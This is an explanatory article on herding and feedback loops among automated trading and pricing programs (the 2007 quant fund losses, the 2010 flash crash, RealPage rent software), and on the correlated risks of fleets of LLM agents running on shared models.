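# Herding of automated agents in markets and what it implies for fleets of AI agents

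## Three market episodes and the terms needed to compare them

Computer programs with different owners sometimes take the same action at the same moment without exchanging messages. Investment funds sell the same shares on the same morning, trading systems at separate firms stop trading within the same few minutes, and competing landlords raise rents together. People commonly call all of this herding. Economists use the word more narrowly, because programs can act alike for several reasons and a remedy for one does little against another. The subject now extends beyond finance because companies have begun to hand decisions to programs built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and many of those programs run on the same few models. None of the market cases required a program that sought power or meant harm.

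In the week of 6 August 2007, several prominent hedge funds (private investment pools for institutions and wealthy clients) that used computer models to choose shares suffered losses that were unprecedented for them. The press reported month-to-date losses of between 5 and 30 percent. On the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began, the wider stock market moved little and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major trouble. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had sold off its portfolio quickly, which moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. They called this explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. On their account, the funds held similar shares because they used similar methods, without any agreement to do so.

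In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4 percent on the day fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the findings of the two US regulators that investigated. A mutual-fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to a share index, at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' fast programs bought the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program speed up. Here the programs were reacting to a market that their own orders were changing.

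The rent case did not involve a crash. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners of apartment buildings. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts and aligned prices among its users. It also alleged that competitors had shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted, which would mean they had some direct contact. RealPage settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing, and its lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to them (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

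### Market vocabulary

An exchange keeps an order book for each thing people trade on it. The book lists standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the book for a share contains offers to buy 100 shares at $50, another 100 at $49 and 100 more at $48. A seller of 100 shares gets $50 apiece. A seller of 300 gets $49 on average and uses up all three offers, so the next seller has to take whatever is offered below $48. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. A market with a lot of liquidity is called deep, and one with little is called thin. Liquidity consists of other traders' offers, which they can withdraw at any moment. On 6 May 2010, standing offers to buy the index contract fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to about $58 million at the lowest point.

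Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. High-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders in fractions of a second, often play a similar role. *The Flash Crash*, a study of that day, uses trading records to confirm that they trade very large volumes but hold small inventories. So a high-frequency trader will buy from a large seller but hold the position only briefly.

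An investor who owns a share has a long position in it and gains when the price rises. An investor who borrows a share and sells it has a short position and gains when the price falls, because they can buy the share back for less. Many of the funds that lost money in August 2007 held long and short positions of about equal size, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. They also used leverage, meaning they borrowed to hold positions larger than their own capital.

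A made-up fund shows how the two combine. It has $10 million of its own money, $40 million of long positions and $40 million of short ones. If every share falls by 2 percent, it loses $0.8 million on the long side and gains $0.8 million on the short side. If its long positions fall by 2 percent while its short positions rise by 2 percent, it loses $1.6 million, or 16 percent of its capital. A similar fund causes this second pattern when it closes its positions quickly, because it sells the shares that both funds own and buys back the shares that both have sold short. The lender may then issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities as a guarantee against further losses, and a fund that cannot meet it has to sell.

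The flash crash centred on the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that follows an index of 500 large American companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Each of the seller's 75,000 contracts represented roughly $55,000 of shares. When the futures are cheap relative to the shares, some traders buy the futures and sell the shares at the same time, which is how a fall in one market spreads to the other.

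### LLM agents and fleets

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders or changing software, with little or no human approval of each step. An ordinary trading algorithm applies a formula written by a programmer. The one that sold on 6 May 2010, for example, aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. An LLM agent instead takes in news, prices, instructions and messages and makes decisions that nobody specified in advance.

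A fleet is many LLM agents working at the same time, run by one operator or by many, often on the same few models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the idea to agents that write code and agents that sort hospital patients as well as to agents in finance. They treat the underlying model as an exposure shared by every agent in the fleet, so one fault can affect them all at once. They also note that agents increasingly read one another's output, call one another as tools and work on the same files. A fleet can therefore combine the links that the market episodes show one at a time. It is unsettled whether LLM traders follow one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews experiments that gave conflicting results, none of which took place in a live market.

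### Copying, a common signal or a common supplier

If fifty funds sell shares in the same airline within ten minutes, an outsider who sees only the trade records could explain the selling in at least three ways.

Perhaps a few funds sold first. The others had research that favoured keeping the shares, but they saw the sales, assumed the sellers knew something, and sold too.

The funds may instead have sold because the central bank raised interest rates at ten o'clock. The airline has large debts, so each fund's own model lowered its valuation, and each fund sold without considering what the others were doing.

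Or all fifty funds subscribe to one vendor's risk software, and that morning's update moved the airline to the list of shares to sell. All fifty sales then result from a single decision by the vendor.

Only the copying funds herd in the strict sense, which means setting aside one's own information to follow what others do. The idea goes back to two 1992 models, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), people receive private signals and decide one after another. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

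Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the result with two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 then receive a private hint that B is better, but the one diner with a hint for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that hint, finds that it cancels her own hint for B, and goes to A because of the initial 51 percent. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice, is in the same position she was, and also chooses A. Everyone reasons correctly, yet all 100 eat at A, although their pooled information makes it practically certain that B is better.

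*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) works through the investment version. Once the people who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two, every later person should invest regardless of private evidence. Even if signals are barely better than a coin toss, there is a more than 93 percent chance that a herd has begun after four decisions. If each signal is right 55 percent of the time, the herd settles on the wrong choice in about 43 percent of cases, only slightly less often than the 45 percent for a lone investor who trusted a single signal.

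The funds that sold on the interest-rate news were making a common-signal response: many actors did the same thing because each reacted separately to the same input, without watching the others. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and use a rise in interest rates as their own example. They regard it as efficient, since investors who face the same facts and the same problem ought to reach similar decisions. (That verdict assumes the facts are right. A false report that every fund believes would produce an equally tidy wave of selling.)

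Trading records rarely distinguish imitation from similar decisions made independently, because they show what people did but not why. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) likewise criticized earlier empirical research for treating any cluster of trades as herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest a useful test, whether the actors could have seen one another in time. They doubt that investors learn of each other's holdings in a single stock soon enough to copy them. By that test, the similar portfolios of August 2007 look more like the work of separate researchers using similar methods than like imitation, though neither paper can prove it.

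Actors with a common signal still interpret the news themselves, and fifty analysts will usually disagree somewhat about what a rate rise does to an airline. A common supplier removes that variety because many actors take the decision itself, or most of it, from one source. The distinction is not sharp, since a landlord can override a recommended rent, and two LLM agents on the same model can have different instructions and data. How much independence remains has to be measured case by case.

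The remedy depends on why the agents acted alike. Against copying, Banerjee suggests keeping the first few people from seeing what anyone else chose, so that they act on their own information and reveal it to everyone who comes after. That would not help with the interest-rate sale, because the funds were not watching each other. The options there are to have funds use different methods or act at different times, or to leave them alone because the airline really is worth less. When the cause is a common supplier, it is efficient to intervene with the supplier. A ban on landlords looking up each other's advertised rents would not have affected RealPage's software. The Justice Department's settlement instead bars the software from using competitors' confidential data when it sets rents, and allows such data in the training of its models only once it is at least twelve months old.

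### What starts a joint move and what enlarges it

So far the signal has come from outside the group of funds. When fifty funds sell an airline's shares, the central bank's rate does not change, but the airline's share price does, and every fund reads that price too. A price is an example of a shared state, which is something that all the actors read and that their actions change. The load on a computer server is another example.

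Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put LLM traders into a simulated market with a simple rule for the price:

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) ÷ number of traders

The factor δ represents how thin the market is. If 100 traders together sell 50 more units than they buy, the price drops by $1 when δ is 2 and by $10 when δ is 20.

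In a feedback loop, actions change the shared state, and the changed state prompts more of the same actions. For example, one fund sells and the price falls. The fall takes a second fund past its loss limit, so it sells too, and the price falls again. The second fund is not herding in the strict sense, because it needs no opinion about what the first fund knew. It is responding to a signal that now includes the effect of other funds' sales. Copying also forms a feedback loop, even when no price moves, because each person who joins the crowd gives the next one more reason to join.

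A loop's gain is the size of the further move that a one-unit move causes, and it determines how much the loop enlarges the original move. With a loop gain of 0.5, a fall of $1 causes a further fall of 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. For gains below 1, the total is the first move multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − gain), so a gain of 0.9 makes the total ten times the first move. At a gain of 1 or more, the moves do not die out by themselves.

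Nagaraj and Lee use this formula to separate the starting cause from the loop. In their model, the harm from each agent is the sum of a shock that hits the whole fleet, an accident specific to that agent, and a fraction of the average harm across the other agents. That fraction is the gain. At 0.5, the fleet carries twice the systemic risk of an otherwise identical fleet whose agents ignore each other. Without the common shock, the individual accidents in a large fleet average out, leaving no swings for the multiplier to amplify, although the average harm is still higher than it would be without interaction. They conclude that interaction amplifies a common risk but does not create one, with one exception. If agents defer to one another more under stress than in calm periods, that change in deference affects the whole fleet at once and is enough to produce swings with no other shock. The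 model is deliberately simple, and its numbers are only illustrations.

The same distinction applies to the market episodes. The August 2007 episode probably began with one hurried sale, which caused losses at many funds because their portfolios overlapped. Funds then cut their positions in response, which pushed prices further and created the loop. In May 2010 a large sell order arrived when traders were nervous, and the loop ran through volume and price. Landlords using the same software could change rents together without any loop, although one may have existed, since rents set on the software's advice could return to it as data.

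An interruption can break a feedback loop without stopping what started it. On 6 May 2010 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price steadied, then began to recover, even though the program that had started the selling kept selling for about six more minutes.

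## Crowded positions and forced selling in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 took days to build up, and a feedback loop involving borrowed money enlarged them. The funds involved chose shares by explicit rules, which computers applied to thousands of companies at once. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) contrasts this with the older practice of studying a few companies in depth and relying on a trader's judgment. A quantitative fund looks for a small advantage on each of many trades, and it can test a rule on past data before investing.

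A value rule buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets, earnings or cash flow, and shorts expensive ones. A momentum rule buys shares that have recently done better than others and shorts those that have done worse. Investors call such characteristics factors when they have been associated with higher or lower returns in the past. Some funds also used a much faster rule, buying shares that had just fallen and shorting shares that had just risen, because they expected part of the move to reverse. A fund using this rule acts partly as a market maker, because it buys when others are eager to sell.

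### Why separate funds held similar shares

Researchers who search the same historical prices and company accounts for patterns that predict returns tend to find the same ones, which Khandani and Lo give as the main reason the funds' portfolios overlapped. Many managers also used risk models from the same few vendors (MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT). The overlap extended beyond quantitative hedge funds because ordinary stock-pickers had adopted many of the same measures of value and earnings quality.

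Pedersen reports that if one manager had a long position in a share, another manager was more likely to be long than short in it. Real funds still differ much more than in the simplest textbook theory, where investors who have the same data and all want the highest return for their risk end up with identical portfolios.

As more money went into these strategies, they earned less. Khandani and Lo calculated the returns, before trading costs, of a fund that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorted the best-performing ones. The average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.15 percent in 2006. Funds could keep up their returns by borrowing more. To match the 1998 return in 2006, a fund would have needed almost four times the leverage, or nearly $8 of positions for every dollar of its own capital. Leverage ratios between 4 and 10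 were common by then.

Funds that buy stocks that have fallen and short those that have risen tend to dampen price swings, and the smaller swings made high leverage look safe. Competition, which Khandani and Lo call an "arms race", also made the borrowing hard to resist. All the funds would have been safer with less debt, but a fund that cut its borrowing alone would have reported lower returns than its rivals.

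By the summer of 2007 the funds were in a crowded trade, a position that many investors hold and would all have to close in the same thin market. Pedersen cites estimates that quantitative managers had $300 billion to $400 billion of long and short positions in shares.

A crowded trade is dangerous whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately pointless strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If the strategy were popular and one large fund closed its portfolio quickly, every other fund that followed it would lose money. A fund that had never heard of the strategy would also lose money if it owned only shares with prime identification numbers, because nearly all primes are odd.

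### How a loss turns into a sale

Suppose funds A and B hold the same shares. Like the fund in the earlier example, each has $10 million of its own money, $40 million of long positions and $40 million of short ones. Traders count both long and short positions when they calculate leverage, so each fund's leverage is 8 to 1, the most its lender allows.

Fund A loses money on mortgages and closes its whole share portfolio to raise cash. Its trades move prices 2 percent against both funds' long and short positions. Fund B has not traded, but it has lost $1.6 million, as in the earlier example, and has $8.4 million left.

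B's positions still add up to $80 million, so its leverage has risen to about 9.5 to 1. With $8.4 million of capital, the lender's limit allows only $67.2 million of positions. B therefore has to close $12.8 million of them, or 16 percent of its portfolio, because of a 2 percent move in prices. The general rule for a fund at its limit is:

share of the portfolio to close = leverage × price move against the fund

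At 2-to-1 leverage the same price move would have required B to close only 4 percent.

B's trades move prices too. If A's $80 million of trades moved them by 2 percent, B's $12.8 million will move them by about another 0.32 percent. That is a loop gain of 0.16, so the chain soon dies out. Six funds like B would have to close $76.8 million of positions between them, almost as much as A did, and the gain would be 0.96. A seventh fund would take it above 1. If market makers step back and each trade moves prices twice as far, three funds are enough for a gain of 0.96.

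These numbers are based on price moves growing in proportion to trades, which is only roughly true in real markets. The example still shows why B's risk manager could easily miss the danger. B's leverage and holdings are the same in every version, but the gain depends on how many other funds hold the same shares and who is left to trade with them.

### From the first sales to the rebound

Khandani and Lo could not see who had traded in August 2007, so they worked out what simple strategies would have earned and used the results as a measuring instrument. Their 2007 paper relies on the rule of buying yesterday's losers and shorting yesterday's winners, known as a contrarian strategy. It sets the size of each position as follows:

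position in a share = −(the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

If the average share rises 1 percent and one company's share falls 2 percent, the strategy buys that company's share in proportion to the 3-point gap. It makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when the shares it bought keep falling. Selling a large portfolio over several days keeps pushing prices in the same direction, so a sudden run of losses for this strategy suggests a liquidation.

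| Day in August 2007 | Return at the basic 2-to-1 leverage | Return at 8-to-1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss at basic leverage was 7.6 times the size of a typical three-day swing. At 8 to 1 leverage, the strategy had lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. Based on the sum of the daily figures, a fund that kept every position until Friday's close would have ended the week down only 1.72 percent. A fund that cut its positions on Wednesday or Thursday locked in much of the loss and missed part of the recovery.

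Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its government bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Funds that traded bonds were selling in distress then too, but the share strategy showed hardly any strain. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms ran both kinds of strategy, and that share strategies had less money in them and used less leverage. Any of these would have kept the gain low.

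Daily returns are too coarse to show when the selling began. In a second study, circulated in 2008 and published in 2011, the authors used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They ranked the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, by five factors. Three measured value (book value, earnings and cash flow, each relative to the share price) and two measured momentum (in share prices and in earnings). For each factor they simulated a portfolio that was long the top tenth of companies and short the bottom tenth.

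The three value portfolios drifted down through July while the momentum portfolios rose. On Wednesday 1 August, between about 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., the book-value and earnings portfolios dropped suddenly and the other three gained a little. Khandani and Lo infer that somebody was closing a portfolio that was long the two factors that fell and short the others.

A longer wave of selling, strongest among financial companies, ran from the market open on Monday 6 August until about one in the afternoon. The contrarian strategy had made a small gain that day on daily data, and the 2007 paper had dated the start of the episode to Tuesday. A fund holding the book-value portfolio at 8-to-1 leverage would have lost 24 percent between the morning of 1 August and Tuesday's close, more than enough to trigger loss limits and margin calls.

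On Wednesday 8 August the losses spread to every group of shares that Khandani and Lo examined, including those grouped by industry or company size. The price-momentum portfolio, which had escaped most of the earlier damage, would have lost about 31 percent in two days at 8 to 1 leverage. Khandani and Lo suspect that market makers had begun to withdraw. By then hedge funds had taken over much of the market-making in American shares, and unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading.

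To see why a market maker might have left, they simulated one that bought the shares that had fallen most over the past five minutes, shorted those that had risen most, and held each position for five minutes. The strategy normally made steady profits. On Monday and Tuesday it lost about 0.01 percent per five-minute period on average, and on Wednesday about 0.19 percent. Anyone who had lost money on Monday and Tuesday could reasonably have concluded that a much larger sale was still under way.

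Prices reversed on Friday 10 August. By Monday's close, all five factor portfolios were within 2 percent of their values on the morning of Wednesday 8 August. The authors think the selling had finished and investors with spare cash had noticed the bargains. A trader who took contrarian positions based on Wednesday's price moves and held them for five days would have earned 8.2 percent without extra leverage.

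Real funds reported losses similar in size to the simulated ones. Khandani and Lo quote *Wall Street Journal* reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week.

### How much of this is inference

The first seller remains unidentified because neither study had the funds' records. A bank or a fund with mortgage losses may have sold its shares because they were the easiest assets to turn into cash. Khandani and Lo also allow that several quantitative managers may each have prudently decided to reduce their borrowing, without realizing how many others held the same shares. In that case nobody forced the first sale. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

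The evidence that somebody was liquidating portfolios of this kind is fairly strong, though indirect. In the week of 6 August, companies' places in the five rankings explained at least 10 percent of the differences in how heavily their shares traded, the highest level of 2007. Shares of companies at either end of a ranking, which such portfolios would buy or short, traded more heavily than those in the middle. The contrarian strategy also lost most on certain groups of medium-sized companies, which the funds had the most reason to trade because the strategy earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. Finally, prices recovered by the next Monday, which would have been unlikely if the companies had really changed in value.

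Pedersen, who was affiliated with the investment firm AQR, adds minute-by-minute evidence. A portfolio that combined value and momentum in large American companies fell in 90 percent of the ten-minute intervals on Tuesday and rose in 75 percent of them on Friday. Prices that respond to news change direction far more often. The portfolio lost about 25 percent in four days, more than 30 times the typical four-day swing according to a well-known commercial risk model. Pedersen attributes this discrepancy to the model's limits rather than to impossibly bad luck. The model was built to capture ordinary price movements and left out the effect of its users all selling together.

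Pedersen also reports that prime brokers, which lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, estimated that quantitative funds cut their total positions by about half. These estimates are closer to the funds' actual positions than any simulation, but he does not identify the brokers or explain how they calculated the figure.

The evidence that market makers withdrew on 8 August is weaker. Trading in most of the factors was no more intense on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, yet the losses were much worse, so Khandani and Lo reason that something else must have changed. Their direct measure of liquidity does not fit the date very well. Liquidity had been poor since late July, and it suddenly worsened on Friday 10 August, when prices were already recovering. The five-minute simulation shows that market makers had a good reason to leave, but it does not show that they left.

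Pedersen's account also puts more weight on July. Banks with losses on credit began selling shares, and some closed their quantitative trading desks. Funds that invest in hedge funds reached their loss limits and asked for their money back. News was also hurting cheap companies directly. Buyout firms had been expected to acquire many of them with borrowed money, which became hard to get. Cheap companies also tended to have more debt, which made them more vulnerable as credit tightened. Some of July's losses were therefore a common-signal response, with investors marking down the same companies for good reasons. This explanation works less well for the second week of August, because the news about credit had not improved by the time prices recovered.

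He compares the episode to a fire in a crowded theatre, where people running from the flames are also endangered by everyone else who is running. A fund may sell before any lender tells it to, because the last to sell gets the worst price.

### Whether an LLM agent would face the same pressures

The August 2007 mechanism requires investors with overlapping positions, something that makes them sell after a loss, and a market too thin to absorb the sales. Using an LLM agent to manage money does not by itself create all three conditions.

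The obligation to sell comes from a loan agreement or from the owner's instructions, such as an order to sell whenever the agent has lost a set amount. An agent that invests a person's savings, with no borrowing and no loss limit, can hold its positions through a bad week. The same agent running fund B would have to close $12.8 million of positions, even if it worked out on Wednesday that shares were falling without any news and would probably recover. Some human managers may well have worked that out in 2007, but knowing it was of little use if their lenders wanted the money back.

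Overlapping portfolios are the condition that LLM agents seem most likely to meet. In 2007, managers reached similar portfolios through separate research on the same data. Agents that run on the same model and read the same company accounts may not even do separate research. Different instructions could still lead them to different portfolios, since an agent saving for someone's retirement should not buy what a short-term trader buys.

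Whether the market can absorb forced sales depends on their total size. An agent with $10,000 of a large company's stock can sell it in a moment. A million such agents hold $10 billion, and none of them would see anything unusual in its own account. Khandani and Lo attribute the losses partly to managers not knowing how crowded their strategy had become. A company that ran a million agents for its customers would have all their positions in its own records and could add them up before any of them had to sell.

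## Algorithms reacting to their own effects in the flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the worst of the fall in prices took less than a quarter of an hour, whereas the losses of August 2007 spread over days through lenders' limits. Part of the feedback loop in 2010 ran through trading volume. The main official account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report on 30 September 2010.

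### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

All times here are Eastern. (Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report with 2:32 p.m. marked as Central time. That is a slip, since their own data place the fall between 1:32 and 1:45 Central.)

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund company in Kansas. It sold futures to hedge its shares, so that a gain on the futures would offset a loss on the shares if the market fell. According to the regulators' figures, the order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year, though Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes it as large but basically unremarkable for a company that had made similar trades for decades.

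The same company had made one other sale of at least this size in the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that accounted for price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a single program that accounted only for volume, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

The program started at 2:32, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought the futures and passed the selling on to the stock market by selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share.

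By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. The high-frequency traders had also begun to sell, shedding about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further as they did. According to the regulators' report, in the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's total.

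At that moment the exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. Stop Logic is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, which was then roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it did each morning, to match the orders that had collected.

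The E-mini steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, followed by SPY, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to sensible prices.

### How the program's sales raised its own speed limit

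Trading volume is usually a reasonable guide to how fast one can sell, because an order of a given size tends to move the price less in a busy market. A program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster when the market is busier.

This fails when the same contracts keep changing hands. Suppose the program sells one contract to a high-frequency trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third. The exchange counts three trades, although nobody has yet agreed to keep the contract. The program then bases its next order on a count that includes all three.

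A simple model shows how much this matters. Let V(t) be the total volume in minute t, B the volume from trading that has nothing to do with the program, and m the number of times intermediaries pass on each contract after first buying it. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells adds 1 + m trades:

V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V(t − 1)

Suppose B is 10,000 contracts a minute and m is 5. In the first minute the program sells 900 contracts, which add 5,400 to the volume, for a total of 15,400. In the second minute it therefore sells 1,386, and the total rises to about 18,300. The increases shrink until volume settles at about 21,700, or 2.2 times B. By then the program is selling nearly 2,000 contracts a minute, more than twice its initial rate, although no new investor has entered the market.

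The steady volume is B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + m)), which rises steeply as m grows:

| Times each contract is passed on (m) | Steady volume | Volume after 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × B | 1.1 × B |
| 5 | 2.2 × B | 2.2 × B |
| 8 | 5.3 × B | 5.0 × B |
| 10 | 100 × B | 13 × B |
| 11 | none; volume keeps growing | 24 × B |

The tipping point is just above m = 10, where the loop gain, 0.09 × (1 + m), reaches 1. A real market would not follow the last two rows for long, because the order would run out or the price would collapse.

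The program sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 and a half minutes, or about 2,600 a minute. If it kept to its 9 percent target, the whole market must have been trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, compared with an average of about 5,900 on the three previous days. At the earlier pace, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell the full order at 9 percent of the volume.

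If B had stayed at 5,900, the model would need m to be nearly 8 to produce volume of 29,000 a minute. If B were instead about 12,600, the average per minute for the whole of 6 May, m would be a little over 5. Both values of m are rough estimates, because nervous investors were also trading more for their own reasons and nobody knows what the volume would have been without the program. They suggest that the loop multiplied the volume several times over but stayed short of the tipping point.

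The price fell because the program was selling faster than longer-term buyers were arriving, not because of the higher volume itself. The volume count did not show this imbalance. The regulators also concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity when markets are volatile. An LLM agent with the same instruction would have started with the same misleading volume figure. It might have noticed the falling price and asked its owner whether to continue, but only if its instructions allowed it to.

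### Why the first buyers did not keep the contracts

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts took part. They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time. An account qualified if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5 percent of the volume it had traded and its holdings stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200, Market Makers. They based the labels on trading from 3 to 5 May, so an account that behaved differently in the crash kept its label.

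On ordinary days the 16 high-frequency accounts did about a third of all trading in the E-mini. Their combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, an average of 250 per account. The market makers' net holdings never exceeded 1,500 contracts, and the intermediaries' combined total stayed below 6,000.

While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries could take on less than a fifth of that excess. Most of it went to a mixed group called Opportunistic Traders. Many of these were probably arbitrageurs, who could hold more futures because they were selling shares at the same time.

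The study also measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. The smallest price move in the E-mini, a tick, is a quarter of an index point. In normal trading, the market makers as a group bought about 15 contracts in the same second for each tick the price fell, which helps to slow a fall. During the crash they bought only about one, and sold about 11 in the next second. Changes in their response at longer delays roughly offset these, so the study concludes that the response shifted in time, though a delay of several seconds matters in a fall this fast.

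The high-frequency traders normally did the reverse, selling about 31 contracts for each tick the price fell. This pattern showed no clear change while the price was collapsing, but the test covers only some 800 seconds of falling prices, so it could have missed a moderate change.

The high-frequency traders may have made the crash worse even if they behaved as usual. A trader who buys a contract and sells it seconds later provides a useful service when a long-term buyer is about to arrive. On 6 May too few long-term buyers arrived in time, so traders who did this were selling into a falling market, as the high-frequency traders did with 2,000 contracts just before the halt. The market makers, who did change their behaviour, kept what they had bought until after the halt.

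High-frequency traders also differed from traditional market makers in when they bought. On ordinary days they accounted for 34 percent of the buying that used up standing offers to sell, but 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought this way at a given price before it rose. The researchers think they were often a fraction of a second ahead of slower traders, taking offers that those traders had not yet updated. No firm in the E-mini market had a duty to keep offering to buy, so high-frequency traders were free to leave when the price fell.

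Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their records also cover only orders that led to trades, so a firm's decision to cancel all its offers and stop trading would not be recorded.

### Separate firms with similar stop rules

Much of the damage in the stock market occurred because firms paused trading. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes this as a second shortage of liquidity, which started when the automated systems of market makers and other large liquidity providers paused. The systems were designed to pause when prices moved beyond set thresholds, so that people could check what was happening before trading resumed.

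The regulators asked firms what their staff had considered at that point. Some wondered whether the prices were data errors, and others were close to their limits on losses or position size. Many feared that the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm that had bought one share and sold another with only half of the pair. A number of them feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about.

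Data delays were another reason for firms to stop trading. Some firms' systems checked incoming prices for consistency, and the public price feeds were running late for many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The regulators concluded that the delays influenced the firms that relied on those feeds, but that the evidence did not support the delays as the cause of the crash.

Each of these rules protects the firm that uses it. Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 1,000 shares of a company at about $40. If one of them pauses, a seller of 4,000 shares will hardly notice. But if all ten pause after a 5 percent fall, none of them will be buying at $38. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly from 3 to 12 percent, seven of the ten will still be buying at $38. No firm can tell whether the others share its threshold, because they do not publish theirs.

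On 6 May some firms lowered the prices at which they would buy, some offered to buy less, and a significant number left the market completely. Brokerage firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. Small investors' stop orders were also turning into sales. As a result, more sell orders reached the exchanges as buyers were leaving.

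The most extreme prices came from stub quotes, which are offers so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade on them. Market makers required to quote at all times could comply by offering to buy at one cent. Once the realistic offers to buy were gone, orders to sell at the best available price went to the stub quotes, and some shares sold for a penny.

The exchange's five-second pause and the firms' own pauses had opposite effects. Stop Logic held back buyers and sellers together, and new orders could collect until the auction. When a market maker paused its own system, it removed a buyer while sellers carried on. The E-mini also traded on a single exchange, so one pause covered the whole market for it, whereas American shares trade on many exchanges. (Regulators have since introduced coordinated halts for individual shares.)

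### Other explanations for the crash

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* emphasizes the link between markets. Arbitrage normally in effect gives a seller of futures access to buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down during the crash. When that happens, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market, which can be extremely expensive.

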